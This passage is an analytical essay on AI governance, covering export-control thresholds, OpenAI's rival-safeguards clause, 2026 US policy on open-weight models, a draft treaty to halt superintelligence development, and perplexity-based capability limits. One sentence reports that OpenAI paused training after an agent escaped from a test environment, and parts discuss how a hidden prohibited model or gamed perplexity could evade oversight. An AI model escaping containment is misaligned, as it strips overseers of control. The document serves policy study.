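The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, but companies didn't have to comply until 15 May. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. The Commerce Department said it wouldn't enforce the rule in the meantime. According to Steptoe, the administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations.

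These objections were to the burden of the whole system and its treatment of other countries. They don't show that the floating threshold was a bad idea. Since nobody ever had to comply with it, there is no evidence of how it would have worked.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

Some companies reason similarly about their own safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling models with dangerous capabilities, defines two levels of serious danger, "High" and "Critical". Under the April 2025 version, if another developer releases a model with a capability at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that capability.

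OpenAI's own conditions allow it to relax its safeguards only if it confirms that the other developer's release has happened and judges that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. The Diffusion Rule was laxer because it lifted the control entirely.

GLM-5.3, which has weak safeguards and public weights, is the sort of release that could trigger this clause. OpenAI could easily stay more protective than that. The condition would prevent OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but OpenAI could still weaken its safeguards a great deal if the least careful developer had hardly any.

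When OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it also considered marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. Its researchers first trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cyber security, imitating what a skilled attacker might do with the weights. Even this version didn't reach the High level. They then compared it with other developers' open models and found that at least one of those nearly matched it on most of the biology tests. OpenAI concluded that its release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

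Only the second finding depended on other developers. If the model had reached the High level, a decision to publish it because similar models were available would have depended entirely on those developers' choices. OpenAI didn't have to make that decision with gpt-oss, so the case is weak evidence of how it would act with a dangerous model.

The slow build-up of risk that Tse and colleagues warn about could happen here too. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 2%, the total increase is about 22% (1.02^10 ≈ 1.22), though each developer could truthfully say it had added very little.

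### Should the line follow the least careful developer?

The best argument for a relative standard is that it removes futile controls. If anyone can download a model, requiring a licence for an equally capable American one doesn't keep the capability from anybody. Foreign customers will use the open model instead, and the American company will lose sales. A licence requirement for GPT-2's weights would be just as futile today. Officials who spend time on such licences also have less time for models that still have no substitute.

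But under a relative standard, the least careful of the capable developers sets the threshold for everyone. That developer may be in another country and may want the threshold to rise. A government that disliked American export controls could weaken them by paying a company to publish good models. A company could also free its own closed model from the controls by publishing a different one that was just as capable. The Diffusion Rule's exemption for published weights made this even simpler, since the company could just publish the controlled model.

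The force of this objection depends on what the control is for. An export licence is meant to deny people a capability, so it fails once they can get the same capability elsewhere. Other duties remain useful, such as reporting serious incidents, which helps regulators understand what goes wrong with a developer's model even if a rival has published an equal one. A similar open model would not have prevented the harms alleged in the lawsuits over GPT-4o. A sensible law could therefore let its secrecy rules lapse when a real substitute becomes available but keep its rules on testing and reporting.

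A relative clause would do more damage in a ban on a level of capability. If the ban lapsed whenever an equally capable model was freely available, a single violator could end it for everyone by publishing such a model. The CWC has no such clause, so a member can't justify keeping sarin on the grounds that a state outside the treaty has some, even though one more stockpile might add little to the danger. The drafters of a ban might accept some futile enforcement to avoid giving violators this power.

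A ban that nobody can enforce isn't worth much either. Once an open-weight model has spread, a government can punish the developer, restrict large companies that offer the model, and try to stop the next one, but it can't undo the release. Keeping the ban makes most sense when some of those measures still reduce harm, or when a clear rule discourages others from publishing something worse.

### The American debate in 2026

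By June 2026 the US government was again using export powers on an AI model, this time without a published threshold. Within days of the release of Fable 5, Anthropic's general-use version of its Mythos-class model, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that officials cited claims that people could bypass the model's safeguards and use it to create cyber threats. The officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. The company suspended access for all customers, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

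The order went further than the Diffusion Rule, which had not restricted the use of models through programming interfaces. It came ten days after the White House published an executive order inviting developers to show the government certain new models before release. Insurance Journal (2026) points out that this earlier order disclaimed any intention of creating a licensing regime. A classified threshold determines which models the earlier order covers, so outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is fixed or changes as frontier models advance.

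In August the White House told the leading AI companies how the voluntary review would work. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that American open-weight models would be exempt. The review would cover only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" cyber abilities, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), though an open model that made a breakthrough might have to undergo review later. If officials take "state-of-the-art" literally, this is another relative standard. A new closed model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would have qualified for review in April, but might not once several better ones existed.

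Shortly before, on 24 July, 32 technology companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, had urged policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open-weight models. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), they accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The signatories have money at stake. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that people need to run open models. Still, Hugging Face's experience with GLM-5.2 gives some support to the point about defenders.

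After Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, much of the argument was about how to compete with Chinese open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) called for the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, and warned that it would otherwise leave the field to China. In October the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposed a legal safe harbour for open weights.

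A safer American model would help if people chose it over a Chinese one, as ordinary businesses plausibly might. It would do little to stop attackers, who can choose whichever model suits them and remove the safeguards. Subsidising better open models could even spread dangerous capabilities faster if the American models overtook the Chinese ones.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models in November. It found that American companies already use these models widely, often in ways that are hard to track, because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models. It also concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Its recommendations include building an American alternative, finding out which models are in use, and penalizing illicit extraction.

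The committee compared the situation to small American carriers buying equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE even after Congress had warned against it in 2012. The comparison works for the danger of relying on a Chinese supplier but less well for misuse, because a carrier can take Huawei's equipment out of its network, but no one can remove GLM-5.3 from every computer it has been downloaded to.

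*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. For a Chinese open-weight model, the most promising chokepoint is probably the supply of advanced chips, before anyone has trained the model. Once the model is published, American law mainly restrains people who intend to obey it. A law against using GLM-5.3 could stop an American hospital from checking its own software with the model, but it wouldn't stop criminals abroad from using it to attack the hospital.

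## A draft treaty: what happens to obsolescence when progress stops

The European, Californian and American rules all assume that developers will keep building better models. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Barnett, drafted a treaty to prevent this. They fear that AI much smarter than people could wipe out humanity, and they want to postpone it, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe. If their treaty worked, the best existing models would stop becoming obsolete, because nobody could legally build better ones.

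### Caps on training, chips and research

The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council, and a technical body would run the inspections. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the CWC. Scher and colleagues also take their "challenge inspections" from the CWC.

The treaty's main limits apply to training:

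| Computation used | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Up to a week | Up to $8,400 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Up to two years | Up to $840,000 |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Over two years | Over $840,000 |
| Over 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned | Over ten weeks | Over $84,000 |

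The times are based on the draft's assumptions about how efficiently the chips run. The costs are based on a price of $3 an hour per chip, the rate Karpathy paid when re-creating GPT-2.

The cap of 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one, and crossing those thresholds only triggers duties. It's also below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that the draft describes as near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. They set the cap low partly because they expected training methods to improve before any treaty took effect.

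A developer who wants to train in the monitored band must first hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors must then approve the run on site and in writing. The developer may use only techniques from an approved list, and the technical body can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. The technical body can also make exceptions, even above the cap, for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

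The treaty enforces all this by controlling chips. Within 120 days, each country must move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities that inspectors can monitor. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and members may not sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty without authorisation. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction, whereas the CWC allows some leeway for munitions that no longer work.

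The treaty also bans research that would lead to more capable general models or make violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Governments would watch them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

### Keeping old capabilities expensive

The research ban is the draft's main answer to falling re-creation cost. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a fixed capability falls threefold a year, the low end of the range in Barnett's later paper. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train when the treaty begins. If efficiency improves by a factor of f each year, someone could train its equal under the cap of 10^24 after t years, where

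10^26 / f^t = 10^24, so t = log 100 / log f

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until an equal model fits under the cap |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 |
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 |
| 1.2-fold | 25.3 |

A halt lasting decades would therefore need the research ban to slow progress to about 1.2-fold a year, unless governments kept lowering the cap. Progress also comes in jumps. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. One such discovery would use up almost 11 of the 25 years.

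Governments can lower the cap, but not easily. The head of the technical body can change it at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, which requires both the United States and China to agree. If one of them had found a better training method and wanted to use it, it could let the emergency cap expire by withholding its approval.

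Inspectors would also have to find smaller clusters. If progress were threefold each year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below two within two years to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues think clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult to find, and they say that monitoring home computers would be wrong even if it were possible.

### Old weights under the draft

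The treaty doesn't recall existing models. According to the draft, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues concluded that a treaty couldn't stop people from using these models but could stop them from making large changes, so the draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of any model older than the treaty.

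This limit addresses the kind of improvement that turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3, although $84,000 of well-chosen training might still achieve a lot. The approved list of techniques and the research ban are meant to stop new methods from getting more out of the same allowance. But the definitions don't specify whether successive runs on one model count together. Inspectors would see any run above 10^22 and could refuse a suspicious series, while smaller runs need no approval.

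A training limit also does not stop the owner of an old model from giving it better tools or more time on each problem. The chip rules restrict this only when it requires a lot of hardware.

The draft cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already had. That treaty made navies scrap dozens of large warships. Scher and colleagues would instead let everyone keep existing AI models that exceed the limit, provided that nobody built more.

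### Analysis: a successful ban makes a hidden model more valuable

Scher and colleagues don't make the argument that follows, but their treaty is a good place to test it.

An old model loses relative value only while the frontier, F(t), rises. An effective ban stops that rise, so the best permitted models keep their relative value for as long as the ban lasts.

Now suppose someone secretly keeps a prohibited model that is g points better than the best legal one, and legal models improve by r points a year. The secret model's advantage lasts for

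T = g / r years

Epoch AI puts the frontier's usual progress at 16.6 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so without a ban everyone else would close a 20-point lead in about 14 months. If a leaky ban let legal models improve by two points a year, closing it would take ten years. Under a perfect ban, legal models wouldn't improve, so they would never catch up.

A hidden stock of sarin behaves very differently. The table below uses the longer of the two half-lives estimated for Iraq's sarin, 20.5 months:

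| Years after the ban | Sarin left | Model's lead with no ban | Model's lead under a leaky ban | Model's lead under a perfect ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| 1 | 67% | 3 points | 18 points | 20 points |
| 2 | 44% | Overtaken | 16 points | 20 points |
| 5 | 13% | Overtaken | 10 points | 20 points |
| 10 | 2% | Overtaken | None | 20 points |

Sarin decays, so anyone who hides it has to keep making more, and inspectors may find the factory, whereas a hidden model can be kept without being replaced. The better the ban works, the more a hidden copy is worth compared with what everyone else has, and the stronger the temptation to keep one. Owners may be willing to give up models that newer ones have overtaken, but under a ban on further progress, no newer models overtake those above the treaty's limit.

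The halt has the opposite effect on newcomers. If the research ban holds, training methods stop improving, so the computation needed to re-create a dangerous model stays high. Someone who never had the model is then in a much worse position than someone who kept a copy.

This draft avoids part of the problem by letting people run existing models, so their owners have no reason to hide them. But it openly preserves those owners' lead. American companies hold most of the best closed models, and a country without one would have to accept that it couldn't build its own. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which Scher and colleagues use as a model, made a similar distinction between states that had nuclear weapons and states that didn't. A ban that also prohibited the use of existing models above some capability level would be fairer in this respect, but it would give their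 owners a reason to hide them.

### What a production ban gains when the weapon decays

In 1988, an article in *Science* proposed using the decay of tritium to force reductions in nuclear weapons. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen that boosts a warhead's explosive force. According to the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, warheads contain an average of about four grams of tritium, which has a half-life of 12.3 years. About 5.5% of it decays each year, so a country has to keep replacing it.

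The American reactors that made tritium had closed over safety problems and contamination. *The Tritium Factor* (Nuclear Control Institute and American Academy of Arts and Sciences, 1989) recounts that some people thought the coming shortage threatened the American deterrent, while others saw a chance for an agreement. Under such an agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop making tritium and shrink their arsenals at the rate it decayed. The two organizations held a workshop on the idea in December 1988. According to the publication's contents, J. Carson Mark spoke on tritium's potential for arms reductions, and the physicist Richard Garwin was one of three respondents.

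If both sides had kept to such a deal, the number of warheads they could fully supply would have followed the same formula as the sarin:

W(t) = W0 × 2^(−t/12.3)

This comes to about 75% of the original number after five years, 50% after 12 and 25% after 25. The approach is attractive because inspectors wouldn't have to find every warhead. Hidden warheads would need fresh tritium just as declared ones would, and any hidden reserve of the gas would decay too. Inspectors could concentrate on the reactors that might be making more tritium.

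The Washington Post reported in February 1989 that supporters also thought production limits could save billions of dollars on new plants. Opponents included senior administration officials. The Los Angeles Times' *Tritium Supply Called Enough for Defense Needs* describes fears in Congress of "unilateral disarmament" because American reactors were idle with no matching Soviet commitment. That possibility had also come up in a presidential debate.

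The United States made a political decision to shrink its arsenal before tritium decay would have forced it to. By August 1993 it planned to cut its stockpile by about 75% from the 1988 level, according to GAO's *Nuclear Materials* (1993). Decay alone would not have forced a cut of that size until around 2013. A smaller arsenal also needed less tritium, and the Department of Energy eventually estimated that it could manage without a new production facility until 2011. *International control of tritium to prevent horizontal proliferation* (1995) still proposed adding tritium to an agreement on ending the production of weapons materials.

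Decay wouldn't have disarmed anyone completely either. The plutonium and enriched uranium in a warhead last far longer than its tritium, so an old warhead would still explode, though with much less force.

An AI model also has lasting and perishable parts. The weights last, but they're useless without chips, and Scher and colleagues say that AI chips typically last only a few years. If factories stopped making them, the world's capacity to run both legal and hidden models would gradually shrink. The draft discusses a production ban only as a fallback in case monitoring fails, because a ban would sacrifice the benefits of permitted AI. But it lets the Executive Council limit annual production to roughly the amount needed for replacement and modest growth.

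A chip ban would work more slowly than "a few years" suggests, though. Owners often replace working chips because better ones are available. In 2025, Thomas trained a small GPT-2-type model on a gaming card first released in 2020. If nobody could make better chips, owners would have less reason to discard the ones they had, and much of the apparent decay would turn out to be obsolescence too.

### Could a hidden model stay useful?

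The hidden model's lead matters only if its owner can run the model. One copy of the 743 GB model from the earlier storage example would fit on sixteen H100s, which have 1,280 GB of memory between them, with over 500 GB left for working memory. A cluster of that size is just small enough to escape the draft's monitoring requirement.

Running it at scale would be much harder to hide. Each copy needs at least ten H100s just to hold the weights, so a thousand copies need about 10,000. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre of that size. The chip rules would therefore do more to hinder a state using a hidden model for a vast research programme than a small group seeking help with one attack.

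The owner might also run the model in a declared data centre and pass it off as a permitted model. Inspectors could limit the speed of the connections between chips, which would make large training runs impractical but still let existing models run. The draft concedes that it's much easier to check whether someone is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing something dangerous.

Hidden models also age, but keeping them usable takes far less effort than replacing spoiled sarin. Their training data stops at a fixed date, so after ten years it might not cover most of the software a model was meant to attack. The owner could supply current manuals and code, or update the model with some further training. A training run of up to 10^22 FLOP costs about $8,400 and needs no approval. Operating skills may also be lost as people leave or forget, though good records and a little practice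 can prevent this.

Better defences are a more serious problem for the hidden model's owner. During a long halt, software makers could spend years using the best permitted models to fix flaws in their products. They would still miss some that only the hidden model could find, but there should be fewer easy targets. Defences against biological and chemical attacks would improve more slowly. T measures how long the hidden model stays ahead of other models, but the model may become less dangerous long before it loses that lead.

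Scher and colleagues are pessimistic about relying on defence. They expect at least one new technology, possibly biological weapons, to be catastrophically dangerous and too hard to defend against. Even where defence can eventually win, they expect attackers to have the advantage for a time. That's a reasonable argument against racing ahead and hoping to adapt. But a halt would also give defenders more time to catch up before anything more capable arrived, which would make a hidden copy less valuable, at least in cyber security.

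### The draft's answers to its critics

The most obvious objection to the treaty is that nobody would sign it. Scher and colleagues accept that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to do so in mid-2025. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, and think political will would follow if leaders understood the risk. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade leaders to act. That may be right, but leaders would first have to believe the estimate, and experts disagree widely about it.

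Critics also ask why governments shouldn't wait until AI is clearly dangerous. According to the draft, nobody can tell in advance when a dangerous ability will appear. Once someone has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, controlling new training is no longer enough. Governments would also have to control how people use existing models, which would be far more intrusive.

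This reply was written for the models of August 2025, which didn't obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. By 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was warning that AI might soon build more powerful versions of itself without human involvement (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). If Amodei is right, a treaty signed now would need much stricter rules for existing models than the draft contains. Further delay would leave governments with even more capable models to exempt or take away.

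Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the draft's research ban is controversial. They call such bans "normally a bad idea" but argue that limiting computation while methods keep improving would only delay the danger. The arithmetic supports this argument. It is less clear whether governments could stop the research, since working on a promising idea takes much less equipment than a large training run.

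Some opponents worry that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. The draft proposes narrow powers and multilateral controls, and it argues that the present course is worse because between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. This will persuade only people who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. Anyone else would be accepting certain surveillance to avoid a speculative concentration of power.

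Others think the treaty is too permissive because it leaves the chips in existence. A country that broke the agreement could begin a dangerous training run quickly, whereas rebuilding a dismantled chip industry might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues say they kept the chips as a compromise, so that people could continue using safe AI, and are optimistic that strong monitoring and enforcement would be enough. A hidden model makes that compromise riskier, because its owner would have a better research assistant than anyone else when the race resumed.

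### Limits that rise with safety

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a less drastic approach on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI developers to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Altman said the limits could rise "as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow". A developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

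In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had earlier argued against trying to stop superintelligence altogether. They wrote that this would be risky and difficult, partly because its cost falls every year and more and more people are trying to build it. They thought stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and Scher and colleagues' system of inspectors and chip registers comes close to one.

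Under a rising limit, models would still become obsolete, but in steps. Suppose the limit rises by ten points every two years. A hidden model with a 20-point lead over the limit would lose it after four years, so cheating would bring less benefit than under a permanent halt. The prohibited level would also move, as it would have under the US Diffusion Rule, but it would depend on developers' safeguards, which are a better basis than what somebody else had published.

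The proposal leaves out the parts that would make it enforceable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that it doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify a penalty. Its only guidance is that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That slightly overstates the problem, since OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment. But if each company judges its own safeguards, it can also decide when to raise the limit.

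Amodei called for a "speed limit" the same day. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and would in future wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Pauses of that length would barely affect how quickly old models become obsolete.

### Measuring the limit by perplexity

Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the common measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had made the case for it eight days earlier as OpenAI's chief scientist. A model that predicts text gives each possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, then

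loss = average of −log p

perplexity = e^loss

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options.

Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit doesn't let a model through just because its developer found a way to train it with less compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity a much better measure than computation for this reason. A regulator wouldn't need to keep adjusting the limit as training methods improved.

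Developers measure perplexity on the base model, before post-training, so it misses what post-training adds. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but pointed out that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems by rewarding success.

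These are some of Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, as the Chinese site Sina Finance reports them. The last column is each model's score on Anthropic's internal index of general capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that banned any loss below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The first three models also show how much a developer can improve a model from roughly the same starting point. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own.

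In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. Using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he fitted a line that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its base model's perplexity and its release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the progress would have continued (95% confidence interval: 35 to 75%).

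At that rate, legal models would overtake a hidden one with a 20-point lead in 2.9 years, compared with 1.5 years without the perplexity limit. The limit would therefore slow obsolescence but not stop it. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models, and developers who could no longer improve their base models would probably put more effort into post-training.

Developers could also cheat by raising a model's perplexity without making it less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z. The model would have infinite perplexity on text containing a Z, but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice a missing Z, but subtler tricks might be hard to distinguish from legitimate changes in training.

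Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing. Their larger worry is that companies would keep discovering better training methods while waiting for permission to use them. Someone could steal those methods, or a company could break the agreement and catch up very quickly. Meanwhile, the computation needed to re-create any prohibited model would keep falling. They would therefore also limit progress in training methods. Scher and colleagues' treaty includes such a limit, and it is the most controversial part.
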